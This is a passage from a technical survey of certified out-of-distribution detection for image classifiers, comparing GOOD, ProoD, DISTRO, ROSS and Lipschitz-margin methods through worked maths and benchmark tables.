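GOOD works much better on tasks whose valid pictures look unlike most photographs. These results are for GOOD₁₀₀, with budgets of 0.3 for handwritten digits and 0.03 for house numbers:

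| Valid pictures | OOD pictures | No attack | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Grey CIFAR-10 photographs | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Digits | Clothing | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.0% |
| Digits | Handwritten letters | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-100 | 99.6% | 97.7% | 97.3% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

The guarantee on house numbers is almost as good as the result with no attack. The network had not trained on any of the test sources, so the low bounds carried over from one collection of photographs to others. They carried over less well to smooth noise, for which the guaranteed AUROC was 73.5%. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that this noise is about as smooth as pictures of house numbers.

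Letters are the hardest case. GOOD₁₀₀ had an average confidence of 27.1% on unaltered letters, compared with 91.5% for an ordinary network. Some of its confident answers are unavoidable, because a handwritten "l" can be indistinguishable from a 1. Other answers do not match human judgement, since GOOD₁₀₀ was fairly confident about "y" but unsure about most examples of "o", which people easily mistake for a zero.

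Under attack, the true AUROC for letters could be anywhere between 3.3% and 53.8%. Either the intervals are too loose or the attacks are too weak, and there is reason to suspect the attacks. To get around the digit networks' zero gradients, Bitterwolf and colleagues raised each picture's contrast as far as the budget allowed before running PGD. They also started PGD from the altered pictures that had worked best against their other networks. Without those transferred starting points, the CEDA network would have appeared much more robust than it was. Better starting points might lower GOOD's score too.

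### Why outliers are cheaper to certify

Networks with guarantees for valid pictures are usually much less accurate. In Mao and colleagues' tests, one of the strongest IBP-based methods classified 79.9% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs correctly and had a certified accuracy of 63.3% at 2/255. At 8/255, these figures fell to 51.6% and 35.0%. Kaulen and colleagues found that careful tuning improves such methods for small perturbations, but that progress on larger ones has stalled. They also found that the usual practice of tuning on the test set inflates published results. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes a different family of methods as the best at 8/255, those that limit the network's Lipschitz constant.

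GOOD₈₀ classified 90.1% of clean photographs correctly with a budget slightly larger than 2/255. The two kinds of guarantee require very different things of a network. To certify a photograph of a cat, the network must score "cat" above every other class throughout the region around the photograph. The weights that separate cats from dogs also widen the intervals, so training has to reduce some of that separation to make a proof possible.

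Around an outlier, the logits only have to stay equal, which a ReLU network can achieve by switching units off. At (−0.5, −0.5) with ε = 0.1, the sums inside the toy network's two hidden units lie in [−0.38, −0.12] and [−0.66, −0.44]. The ReLUs turn both ranges into exactly zero, so no uncertainty remains and the certified confidence is 50%, the lowest possible with two classes. This doesn't restrict the network's output at (1, 0), where both units are on. The zero gradients in GOOD's digit networks suggest that they also switch units off around outliers.

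Accuracy also doesn't measure all the harm that GOOD's training can do. A photograph counts as correctly classified if the right class has the largest logit, even if its probability is only 30%. Training can therefore lower confidence on valid pictures and make detection worse without affecting accuracy. Compared with outlier exposure, GOOD₈₀ lost 0.6 points of accuracy but 6.8 points of AUROC on unaltered CIFAR-100 pictures. GOOD also doesn't protect against attacks that make the network mistake one valid class for another.

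### Depth and the number of classes

Intervals become looser with every layer, because each layer loses information about which values can occur together. Mao and colleagues calculated how quickly this happens in networks with random weights and no ReLUs. With two layers and 500 hidden units, the average exact range is 5.6% as wide as IBP's. With four layers of at least this width, it is at most 0.3% as wide. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) links the imprecision to the fact that every useful classifier gives the same output for some different inputs.

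Training on the bounds only partly counteracts the looseness. When Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers. Widening the networks kept raising it, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

GOOD's CIFAR-10 network therefore has only eight layers, but they are wide. It takes up 135 megabytes, nearly all of it in one fully connected layer with about 34 million weights. Meinke and colleagues report about 91% accuracy for this approach on CIFAR-10, while an ordinary ResNet18 reached 95.0% in their tests. Most of that gap probably comes from the architecture, because GOOD's eight-layer network reached only 90.1% even with ordinary training.

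One alternative is to train a network without bounds and then apply a more precise verification method. Meinke and colleagues report that another group tried this on ACET networks and obtained significantly weaker guarantees than GOOD's.

More classes make training harder as well. With K classes, GOOD's loss depends on the largest of K² logit gaps, so there are 100 gaps for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100. When Meinke and colleagues ran the original code on CIFAR-100 with the CIFAR-10 settings, accuracy stayed below 25%. Different settings might have worked better, but the method was sensitive even on CIFAR-10. GOOD₈₀'s accuracy there fell to 87.4% when they retrained it with a different set of outliers.

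The ProoD paper also found that no existing method, including GOOD, could prove a useful limit on FPR95 under attack. ProoD does not solve this, but it avoids GOOD's loss of accuracy by certifying a small separate network and using an ordinary one for classification.

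## ProoD: a certified detector joined to an ordinary classifier

GOOD uses one network both to classify inputs and to keep interval bounds tight, which limits the network's depth and accuracy. ProoD (Provable out-of-Distribution detector), by Meinke and colleagues, combines two networks instead. A small detector estimates the probability that an input is in-distribution, and interval bounds certify that estimate. A large classifier with no certificate predicts the class.

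### Combining the two outputs

Let p(i|x) be the detector's estimate that x is in-distribution, and p(y|x,i) the classifier's probability for class y, assuming that it is. If x is OOD, it carries no information about the class, so each of the K classes gets 1/K. Adding the two cases gives

p(y|x) = p(y|x,i) · p(i|x) + (1 − p(i|x))/K

CCU's formula has the same form but uses density models in place of the detector. As with CCU, the mixing never changes the order of the classes, so ProoD has exactly the same accuracy as its classifier.

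An attacker may be able to push p(y|x,i) to any value, but it cannot exceed 1. Substituting 1 gives

p(y|x) ≤ 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · p(i|x)

The right-hand side does not depend on the classifier, so an upper limit on p(i|x) across a region around an OOD input is enough to certify the whole region. For example, if there are ten classes and the detector's output provably stays at or below 0.1, confidence cannot exceed 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19, even if the attack makes the classifier completely certain of a class.

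On unaltered OOD images, the low confidence comes mainly from the classifier, which learns through outlier exposure to give them nearly equal class probabilities. A detector error cannot then make the joint confidence high. If the classifier's highest probability is 0.15 and the detector wrongly puts p(i|x) at 0.9, the joint confidence is still only 0.145. The detector matters when an attack has made the classifier confident.

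### Low confidence far from the data

The detector is also a ReLU network, so its own output could become extreme far from the data. It computes p(i|x) = 1/(1 + exp(−g(x))) from a single score

g(x) = ⟨w, h(x)⟩ + b

where h(x) holds the values of the last hidden layer. If g grew without limit, the detector would become certain that distant inputs were valid. Meinke and colleagues prevent this by making every entry of w negative. Training adjusts unrestricted numbers vⱼ and sets wⱼ = −exp(vⱼ). A ReLU's output is never negative, so each unit in the last hidden layer can only lower the score.

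The proof considers the input βx as β grows. As in the theorem of Hein and colleagues, βx eventually stays in one region, where the last hidden layer equals βUx + d for a fixed matrix U and vector d. The layer's values cannot be negative however large β becomes, so no entry of Ux is negative. If at least one entry is positive, ⟨w, Ux⟩ is negative and g falls toward minus infinity. Then p(i|βx) tends to 0 and every class probability tends to 1/K.

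Suppose a detector has the same two hidden units as the toy network and computes the score g = 3 − 2h₁ − 2h₂. At (1, 0), g is 0.6 and p(i|x) is 0.65, which lowers the toy classifier's confidence from 0.843 to 0.721. At (5, 0), g is −9, and confidence drops from 0.9998 to 0.5001.

The proof does not cover directions in which Ux is zero. In the direction (−1, 0), both hidden units are off, so g is 3 and p(i|x) stays at 0.95 however far the input moves. A separate classifier could be confident there. Meinke and colleagues searched for such directions in a trained detector. From each of 100 random starts, they ran 40,000 gradient steps to raise g. In every direction they found, p(i|x) still fell to zero.

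*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class that dominates the original ones far from the data. Both guarantees have limited practical value for image classifiers, because pixel values cannot leave their legal range. ProoD's protection against small changes to real pictures depends entirely on the interval bounds.

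### Training in two stages

The first stage trains only the detector. It minimizes

E_in [ log(1 + exp(−g(x))) ] + E_out [ log(1 + exp(ḡ(z))) ]

where ḡ(z) is the interval upper limit on g for all changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value around the outlier z. The first term raises the score on valid pictures, and the second lowers the worst-case score around outliers. GOOD has to bound the gap between every pair of classes, but this loss needs one bound per outlier, however many classes there are. Meinke and colleagues found that training was much more stable as a result.

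The CIFAR detectors have five layers with weights and take up 11 megabytes, compared with 135 for GOOD's network. The outliers come from OpenImages, a large collection of photographs. The researchers avoided 80 Million Tiny Images for their main results because its creators had withdrawn it over offensive labels.

Before the second stage, ProoD adds a constant Δ to the detector's score. The first loss gives equal weight to valid pictures and worst-case outliers, as if half of all inputs were OOD. This makes p(i|x) low even for many valid pictures, which can make unaltered OOD pictures harder to detect. Adding Δ multiplies the odds that an input is valid by exp(Δ). With Δ = 3, for example, the odds rise about twentyfold. A certified limit of 0.1 on p(i|x) then becomes 0.69, and with ten classes, the limit on confidence rises from 0.19 to 0.72.

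Meinke and colleagues tried whole-number values from 0 to 6 for the shift Δ, testing each on pictures from the same source as the training outliers. Among the values that detected unaltered pictures better than outlier exposure, they chose the one with the highest guaranteed AUROC. If none did, they chose the one with the highest ordinary AUROC. They did not learn Δ during training, because training would make it large to increase confidence on valid pictures, and the guarantee would disappear.

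The second stage freezes the detector and trains the classifier, a ResNet18 for CIFAR. The loss is the same as in outlier exposure, but it applies to the joint output p(y|x), so the classifier learns to work with this detector. The detector can also be attached to a classifier that was trained separately. On flower photographs, in the test described below, doing so lowered the guaranteed AUROC from 57.5% to 50.1%, but it could still be useful when retraining a deployed classifier is impractical.

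### Accuracy and detection

For CIFAR-10, ProoD classified 95.0% of test photographs correctly, compared with 94.9% for outlier exposure and 87.4% for GOOD₈₀. The table gives AUROC without an attack, under attack and guaranteed, in that order, at a budget of 0.01. All three methods trained on OpenImages outliers:

| OOD pictures | Outlier exposure | GOOD₈₀ | ProoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 91.1 / 0.9 / 0% | 76.7 / 57.1 / 47.1% | 89.8 / 46.8 / 46.1% |
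| House numbers | 97.3 / 0.0 / 0% | 90.8 / 76.8 / 43.4% | 98.3 / 54.1 / 53.3% |
| Classrooms | 100.0 / 2.7 / 0% | 97.4 / 93.6 / 70.6% | 100.0 / 59.7 / 58.3% |
| Smooth noise | 99.9 / 1.5 / 0% | 96.2 / 89.9 / 72.9% | 99.9 / 38.8 / 38.2% |

ProoD matches outlier exposure on unaltered pictures and adds a guarantee with almost no loss of performance on them. But its guarantee is weaker than GOOD₈₀'s on three of the four sources, and GOOD₈₀ does better under attack on all four. For CIFAR-100 pictures, ProoD's AUROC under attack is slightly worse than guessing.

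Meinke and colleagues also trained ProoD on CIFAR-100 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet's animal pictures into nine classes. The outliers for Restricted ImageNet were the remaining ImageNet pictures. GOOD's training had failed on CIFAR-100, so the comparison here is only with outlier exposure:

| Valid pictures | OOD pictures | Outlier exposure, no attack | ProoD, no attack | ProoD, attacked | ProoD, guaranteed |
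|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.4% | 76.6% | 17.4% | 17.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 92.3% | 91.5% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Classrooms | 100.0% | 100.0% | 23.1% | 22.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Smooth noise | 99.5% | 98.9% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 96.9% | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 99.7% | 99.8% | 67.9% | 67.4% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Cars | 99.9% | 99.9% | 66.2% | 65.7% |
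| Restricted ImageNet | Smooth noise | 98.0% | 98.6% | 53.5% | 52.7% |

ProoD's accuracy was again close to that of outlier exposure, at 77.2% compared with 77.3% on CIFAR-100 and 97.3% compared with 97.1% on Restricted ImageNet. Under attack, outlier exposure's AUROC was at most 1.9% on any of these sources. The Restricted ImageNet results were, to the researchers' knowledge, the first worst-case OOD guarantees for high-resolution images. Flowers were the hardest photographs to certify, which the researchers attributed to images of insects sitting on flowers in the valid data.

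The attacked and guaranteed figures differ by at most 1.4 points on all twelve combinations. Most defences have only an attacked figure. AROS, for example, kept an AUROC of 80.1% when Mirzaei and Mathis attacked it at 8/255, but it has no certificate. At the same budget, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, ProoD's AUROC is much lower, at 41.0% under attack and 39.2% guaranteed, but its worst-case AUROC is known to lie between these two figures.

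### What limits the guarantee

The bounds are so close to what attacks achieve that a more precise verification method would barely help. The small detector limits the guarantee. For any valid picture x, the joint confidence is at most 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · p(i|x). If this confidence exceeds the certified upper bound for an OOD picture z, p(i|x) must be higher than the certified upper bound on p(i|z), so ProoD's guaranteed AUROC can never exceed the detector's own guaranteed AUROC.

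At telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, the detector alone had an AUROC of 62.9% without an attack and a guaranteed AUROC of 57.1% under attack. Most of its weakness therefore comes from poor recognition of unfamiliar pictures rather than vulnerability to attack. Meinke and colleagues tested ten architectures with five to eight layers and found no relation between size and guaranteed AUROC.

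Joining the detector to a classifier lowered the guarantee further, from 57.1% to 46.1%. The bound assumes that the classifier is completely certain about the OOD picture, but uses its actual confidence for the valid picture. Adding Δ makes this worse. Suppose there are ten classes, the classifier gives a valid picture 90% confidence, and the detector puts p(i|x) at 0.5 for that picture and at most 0.3 for an OOD picture. The joint confidence is 0.50 for the valid picture and at most 0.37 for the OOD picture, so the valid picture is guaranteed to rank higher. With Δ = 3, these values become 0.86 and 0.91, so that ranking is no longer guaranteed.

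This probably explains much of the poor result on CIFAR-100, where Δ was 5 and the classifier gives valid pictures lower confidence. The detector alone had a guaranteed AUROC of 52.1% against CIFAR-10, but the joint system had only 17.3%.

An attack can also get past an ordinary threshold even when the guaranteed AUROC is positive. At the FPR95 threshold, the CIFAR-10 version of ProoD accepted 98.7% to 100% of attacked pictures from the four sources. The Restricted ImageNet version accepted every attacked picture, including those of aircraft, for which its guaranteed AUROC was 67.4%. Benefiting from the guarantee would require raising the threshold and rejecting many more valid pictures. By contrast, GOOD₈₀ accepted only 24.7% of attacked classroom photographs at the FPR95 threshold.

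ProoD also adds training time. The CIFAR detector took about 16 hours to train on one graphics card, while the classifier took 4 hours and 20 minutes. The researchers say a tenth of the detector's training would have been enough, with slightly worse results.

### The choice of outliers

ProoD needs a suitable collection of outliers, and *Out-of-Distribution Data*, the survey of such methods, lists heavy reliance on outlier quality as a weakness of the whole approach. Meinke and colleagues repeated the CIFAR experiments with 80 Million Tiny Images. These are the results for ProoD on CIFAR-10, with Δ = 3 in both cases:

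| OOD pictures | No attack, OpenImages | No attack, Tiny Images | Guaranteed, OpenImages | Guaranteed, Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 89.8% | 96.0% | 46.1% | 41.9% |
| House numbers | 98.3% | 99.5% | 53.3% | 48.8% |
| Classrooms | 100.0% | 99.6% | 58.3% | 47.6% |
| Smooth noise | 99.9% | 99.7% | 38.2% | 55.8% |

Changing the outliers shifted the guaranteed AUROC by 4 to 18 points, not always in the same direction as ordinary detection. By comparison, across five training runs with Tiny Images, the guaranteed AUROC for CIFAR-100 pictures had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. ProoD is therefore much more consistent from run to run than ACET or ATOM.

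On CIFAR-100, using Tiny Images as the training outliers led to a smaller shift, Δ = 1, and a better guarantee against every source. For house numbers, the guaranteed AUROC rose from 19.7% to 33.9%. But the AUROC on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures was 80.5%, which is 3.4 points below the 83.9% for outlier exposure with the same outliers and harder to call a negligible loss.

The number of training outliers may matter less for the guarantee. In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Franco, Korth and colleagues retrained ProoD for CIFAR-10 with only 50,000 OpenImages pictures. The retrained network had a guaranteed AUROC of 63.4%, averaged over several sources, compared with 59.6% for a network that Meinke and colleagues had released. Its FPR95 on unaltered OOD pictures was worse (16.0% versus 5.5%).

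Training on pictures from a collection does not ensure a strong guarantee for other pictures from that collection. The CIFAR-10 version of ProoD, which was trained on OpenImages, had a guaranteed AUROC of 47.7% on unseen OpenImages pictures, lower than on pictures of house numbers. Its highest guaranteed AUROC was 82.2%, on one set of cropped scene photographs.

Noise was among the hardest inputs to certify. The CIFAR-100 detector trained on OpenImages had an AUROC of 29.6% on unaltered smooth noise, so it usually rated the noise as more likely to be in-distribution than a real CIFAR-100 photograph. When the detector is joined to the classifier, this failure isn't visible until an attack fools the classifier.

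The results for uniform noise are less clear. The CIFAR-10 version had a guaranteed AUROC of only 35.0%, but its AUROC under attack was 94.7%. Meinke and colleagues suspect that a stronger attack would lower the AUROC under attack. Alternatively, the bound may be too pessimistic here, because it assumes a completely fooled classifier. Outlier exposure without a detector kept an AUROC of 98.2% in the same test, so fooling the classifier from uniform noise may be difficult within such a small budget.

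### Altered valid pictures

ProoD guarantees nothing about altered valid pictures. Meinke and colleagues left out such a guarantee to preserve accuracy, so an attacker who changes a picture of a cat until the classifier labels it a dog faces an ordinary classifier. When Franco and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 photographs with AutoAttack at a budget of 2/255, ProoD classified 2.7% correctly and an ordinary network 2.2%. At 8/255, ProoD classified none correctly. An attacker could also try to lower p(i|x) until the system rejects a valid picture. The detector's training does nothing to prevent this, since it uses worst-case scores only for outliers.

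Meinke and colleagues attached the ProoD detector to a classifier that already resisted attacks on valid pictures, an adversarially trained network with 87.4% clean accuracy and 58.5% accuracy under attack at 8/255. The detector left both figures unchanged. With CIFAR-100 pictures altered by up to 0.01, the AUROC was 75.3% without the detector and 75.6% with it, far above the 46.8% of standard ProoD. But the guaranteed AUROC was only 14.3%, probably because adversarially trained classifiers are less confident on valid pictures. Almost all of this system's measured robustness to OOD attacks came from the classifier, which the certificate does not account for.

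## Randomized smoothing: DISTRO and ROSS

ProoD certifies only a small detector, because interval bounds become too loose in large networks. Randomized smoothing works with a network of any size or design. It replaces the network's output with the average output over many noisy copies of the input, and a theorem bounds how fast that average can change as the input changes. But each certificate requires thousands of runs of the network and holds only with high probability.

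### Why the average cannot change quickly

Let h(x) be any score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a network gives to one class. The smoothed score is

p(x) = E[ h(x + η) ]

where η is random noise, with a separate normally distributed value for each pixel value. The noise has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and E is the average over all such noise. The network's own score can jump between two nearly identical pictures. But the noisy copies of one are almost indistinguishable from the noisy copies of the other, so the two averages must be close.

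Let Φ(t) be the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of Φ. Moving the input by an l2 distance r changes Φ⁻¹(p) by at most r/σ. Salman and colleagues proved this in 2019, and Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) state it in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks.

The proof bounds the slope of p in one direction, which is the average of h times the noise in that direction, divided by σ². For a given p, this slope is largest when h is 1 for the share p of copies whose noise goes farthest in that direction and 0 for the rest. The largest slope is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the height of the normal curve. Since the slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), the chain rule gives Φ⁻¹(p) a slope of at most 1/σ in that direction.

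Now suppose that an attacker changes an OOD input by a total length of at most r, and let p′ be the smoothed score afterwards. Then Φ⁻¹(p′) is at most Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ. Applying Φ, which always increases, to both sides gives the certificate:

p′ ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ )

For example, let p = 0.2, with noise σ = 0.25 and a change of length r = 0.1, so r/σ = 0.4. Then Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.84, adding 0.4 gives −0.44, and Φ(−0.44) is 0.33, so no change of that length can raise the smoothed score above 0.33.

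A score h reaches this limit exactly if it is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. If 20% of the noisy copies land beyond the boundary, the input is 0.84σ away from it. Moving the input 0.4σ closer leaves it 0.44σ away, and 33% of the copies then land beyond the boundary.

For a classifier, the same bound applies to the smoothed probability of each class. Because the limit rises with p, the limit for the largest probability covers all the others. A detector with threshold τ therefore provably rejects every altered version of an OOD input as long as

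r < σ · ( Φ⁻¹(τ) − Φ⁻¹(p) )

With τ = 0.5, p = 0.2 and σ = 0.25, this covers changes up to a length of 0.21.

### Noise, sampling error and cost

More noise gives a stronger limit but hides what the picture shows. This makes smoothing a poor substitute for interval bounds when the attacker can change every pixel value. A change of 0.01 to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture has an l2 length of 0.55. With σ = 0.25, the limit for an input with p = 0.2 would be 0.92, which is nearly useless. Lowering it to 0.33 would take noise with a standard deviation of 1.4, which is more than the range from black to white.

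Nobody can compute the exact average for a large network, so researchers estimate it from n noisy copies and add a margin for sampling error. By a standard inequality, the true p is at most the measured average plus

√( ln(1/α) / (2n) )

except with probability α. Take a measured average of 0.2 and α = 0.001. With 100 copies, p could be as high as 0.39, and the certified limit in the example rises from 0.33 to 0.54. With 10,000 copies, p is at most 0.22 and the limit is 0.35.

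α is the chance of a false certificate. At α = 0.001, certifying 10,000 pictures could produce about ten false certificates. Repeating the procedure on a picture until it passes would increase the risk. The certificate applies to the exact average score, but a deployed detector has to estimate each picture's score from a limited set of copies, so it could occasionally accept a picture whose exact score is below the threshold.

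Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, smoothed a classifier that can answer "uncertain" instead of naming a class. They give two certificates for a picture that the classifier labels confidently. The first is a distance within which it keeps the same confident label. The second is a distance within which it may become uncertain but never switches to a different confident label. They used 100,000 copies per picture for most of their networks, with α = 0.001.

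An OOD detector needs the opposite guarantee, that an input which starts as uncertain stays uncertain. The theorem behind their certificates can provide this too, because it treats "uncertain" as one more class. If a share p_u of the noisy copies come out as uncertain and the most common class gets a share p_b, the answer stays the same for any change shorter than

(σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_u) − Φ⁻¹(p_b) )

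With shares of 0.8 and 0.1 and σ = 0.25, that distance is 0.27.

### DISTRO: removing noise before classification

An ordinary classifier makes many mistakes on noisy pictures, so smoothing needs either a classifier trained on noisy pictures or a way to remove the noise. DISTRO, by Franco and colleagues, adds random noise to the input, removes it in a single step with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones), and passes the result to ProoD's classifier. This is meant to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise. More denoising steps would do harm, because the diffusion model would increasingly add content that wasn't in the original picture.

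ProoD's certified detector still receives the original input, and DISTRO combines the two outputs with ProoD's formula. DISTRO needs no new training if a suitable diffusion model already exists, as one did for CIFAR-10.

The table gives AUROC for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight OOD sources. The attack and the l-infinity guarantee both use a budget of 0.01. The last column contains what Franco and colleagues report as an l2 guarantee:

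| Network | No attack | Attacked | Guaranteed, l-infinity | Reported l2 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 24.5% | 0% | 48.9% |
| Outlier exposure | 98.8% | 37.9% | 0% | 46.9% |
| ACET | 97.2% | 93.0% | 0% | 60.2% |
| ATOM | 98.8% | 44.7% | 0% | 97.2% |
| GOOD₈₀ | 93.1% | 78.1% | 57.5% | 36.5% |
| ProoD | 98.7% | 64.2% | 59.6% | 52.4% |
| DISTRO | 98.7% | 83.2% | 59.5% | 89.0% |

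The denoiser raised ProoD's AUROC under attack by 19 points without worsening detection of unaltered pictures. At the FPR95 threshold, DISTRO accepted 34.6% of attacked OOD pictures as in-distribution, compared with 86.5% for ProoD. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC under attack rose from 43.8% to 62.8%.

The l-infinity guarantee did not improve, because it comes entirely from ProoD's detector. The gap between the attacked and guaranteed figures is 24 points, compared with 5 for ProoD. Some of that gap may come from weak attacks. DISTRO draws new noise on every run, and Franco and colleagues acknowledge that this makes standard attacks much less effective. They also ran a version of AutoAttack meant for randomized defences on valid pictures, but the attacks they list for OOD pictures do not include one.

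DISTRO also protects valid pictures, which ProoD does not. Under AutoAttack at 2/255, it classified 73.3% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. An outlier-exposure classifier with the same denoiser in front of it, but no certified detector, reached 73.0%, so nearly all of this robustness comes from the denoiser.

The accuracy on clean photographs was 95.5%, the same as ProoD's, but it was probably lower at the noise level used in the l2 tests (σ = 0.12). At that level, 82.8% of photographs had a certified correct label, which requires more than half of a photograph's noisy copies to get that label. Even if all the copies of those photographs and half the copies of the others were labelled correctly, the average accuracy on a single copy would be only about 91%.

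### What DISTRO's l2 figure measures

Franco and colleagues did not use the certificate derived above. Their theorem applies only when the smoothed confidence p is greater than 0.5. It limits the confidence after an attack to

p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p)

for changes shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p). Once p passes about 0.66, this limit is greater than 1 and rules nothing out. Below 0.5 the theorem gives no limit, and Franco and colleagues set the score to 0. That is generous to the detector, since an OOD picture with p = 0.49 counts as perfectly safe although a short change might push it well above 0.5.

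They also used this limit as the score for valid pictures, although a guaranteed AUROC normally uses the actual scores of those pictures. Because the limit always rises with p, it ranks pictures in the same order as p. The reported figure is therefore the AUROC of the smoothed confidence without any attack, except that all scores below 0.5 are tied. The calculation doesn't use a perturbation budget, which is why ATOM can score 97.2% here and only 44.7% under an actual attack.

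DISTRO's 89.0%, compared with ProoD's 52.4%, still indicates that denoising keeps the classifier's confidence informative when the noise is random. Franco and colleagues warn that their l2 and l-infinity results are not comparable, and note that the l2 results include any radius above zero.

The same smoothed scores could give a real l2 guarantee. By the certificate above, a valid picture with score p_v outranks every altered version of an OOD picture with score p_o if

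Φ⁻¹(p_v) − Φ⁻¹(p_o) > r/σ

The guaranteed AUROC for a budget r is the share of pairs that meet this condition. When σ = 0.12, a pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 meets it for changes of length up to 0.25.

### ROSS: the median and spread of noisy scores

ROSS, by Stoica and colleagues, needs only 25 noisy copies of an input and no retraining. It scores each copy with an existing detector, then computes the median score m and the median absolute deviation d, the typical distance of the scores from m. The idea is that the score is stable around valid inputs but fluctuates around OOD inputs.

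A stable score is not enough, because some OOD inputs get a low score on every copy. ROSS therefore rewards stability only when the median is above a level s, which 95% of held-out valid pictures exceed:

S = min(s, m) + max(0, m − s) · (1 + λ/d)

The constant λ is 0.05. Suppose s = 0.6 and two pictures both have a median of 0.9. The one with a spread of 0.02 gets a final score of 1.65, and the one with a spread of 0.1 gets 1.05.

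Stoica and colleagues used PGD to attack OOD pictures from several sources. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, the AUROC of the plain confidence score fell to 3.8%. Applying ROSS to the confidence score raised it to 52.7%, which is close to guessing (50%), and at the FPR95 threshold the detector still accepted about 90% of the attacked pictures. The best version there, which starts from an estimate of the distance to the classifier's decision boundary, reached 58.8%. On CIFAR-100, applying ROSS to the confidence score raised the AUROC from 5.7% to 37.5%.

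The robustness comes at the expense of ordinary detection. These are the AUROCs for different amounts of noise, using GEN, a score similar to entropy, on CIFAR-10:

| Noise σ | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 77.7% | 55.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 79.3% | 66.7% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 (default) | 84.7% | 78.8% | 71.6% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 57.7% | 57.2% | 50.5% |

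With the most noise, attacks hardly matter, but the detector barely works without them.

The spread is less well supported than the median. On CIFAR-100 without an attack, the spread alone had an AUROC of 34.4%, so valid pictures tended to have less stable scores than OOD ones, which is the opposite of the pattern ROSS relies on. The spread also can't change which pictures score above the threshold s, because the final score exceeds s exactly when the median does. ROSS still lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 53.8% to 45.8% with the GEN score. Under the formula, this is possible only if more than 95% of the test photographs had medians above s, which puts the FPR95 threshold in the range where the bonus applies.

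Stoica and colleagues report empirical results and no certificate, although ROSS's use of the median would allow one. With enough copies, ROSS accepts a picture at the threshold s when more than half of the copies score above s, so the bound on smoothed scores applies to that share. With σ = 0.1, if 20% of an OOD picture's copies score above s, the bound guarantees rejection only for changes shorter than 0.084. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a much longer change, of length 1.74.

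ROSS's measured robustness may also be too high. In the main tests, PGD took 40 steps along the gradient of the base score on the noise-free image, so it did not target ROSS itself. In an appendix, Stoica and colleagues describe an adaptive attack that averages the gradient over noisy copies. They report its result only for ROSS with five copies at a budget of 4/255, where it was weaker than the main attack and left AUROC about 3 points higher. They explain that averaging over random noise gives a less precise gradient than the base score does.

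That explanation is plausible, but it also suggests that the adaptive attack was badly tuned. An attacker who knows the whole defence can always use the simpler attack instead, and can average over hundreds of copies even if the detector uses only 25. According to the appendix, attacks that don't use gradients could not reliably lower the score within 8/255. This is some evidence against gradient masking, though no figures are given for those attacks.

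ROSS is at least fast, taking 11.4 milliseconds per picture compared with 9.6 for the plain confidence score, because the 25 copies can run together on a graphics card. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) also add a detector to an unchanged classifier. Their detector combines three scores, one of which measures how much the prediction varies when the picture is flipped or cropped. It had a higher average AUROC than 15 other detectors on four ImageNet networks, but the attacks targeted only the classifier and did not take the detector into account. Gursoy and Mansard, too, describe their result as empirical.

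### Lipschitz margins

Networks with a known Lipschitz constant can certify predictions without sampling. Their designers prevent each layer from increasing the distance between two inputs, so the constant L of the whole network is at most 1. A change of length r can move the gap between any two logits by at most √2 · L · r. If the top class leads the next by q, no change shorter than q/(√2 · L) can alter the prediction. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 has a lead of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 photograph, but the lead disappears within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a certified distance of about 0.24 on the same photograph. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates of comparable size.

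The same reasoning could limit confidence on OOD inputs. If an input has ten equal logits and L is 1, a change of length 0.25 can create a gap of at most 0.35 between any two logits, which keeps confidence below 14%. But the valid photograph in the example has a lead of only about 0.34, so the network would be hardly more confident about the photograph than about the OOD input. A useful detector would need much larger leads on valid pictures.

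These certificates are guaranteed in theory, but software can still issue false ones. Brau and colleagues describe a certifier that certified 98.4% of MNIST test digits as robust to changes of length 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. One common cause is estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant with a method that approaches the true value from below. Stopping the method early makes L too small and the certified distance too large.

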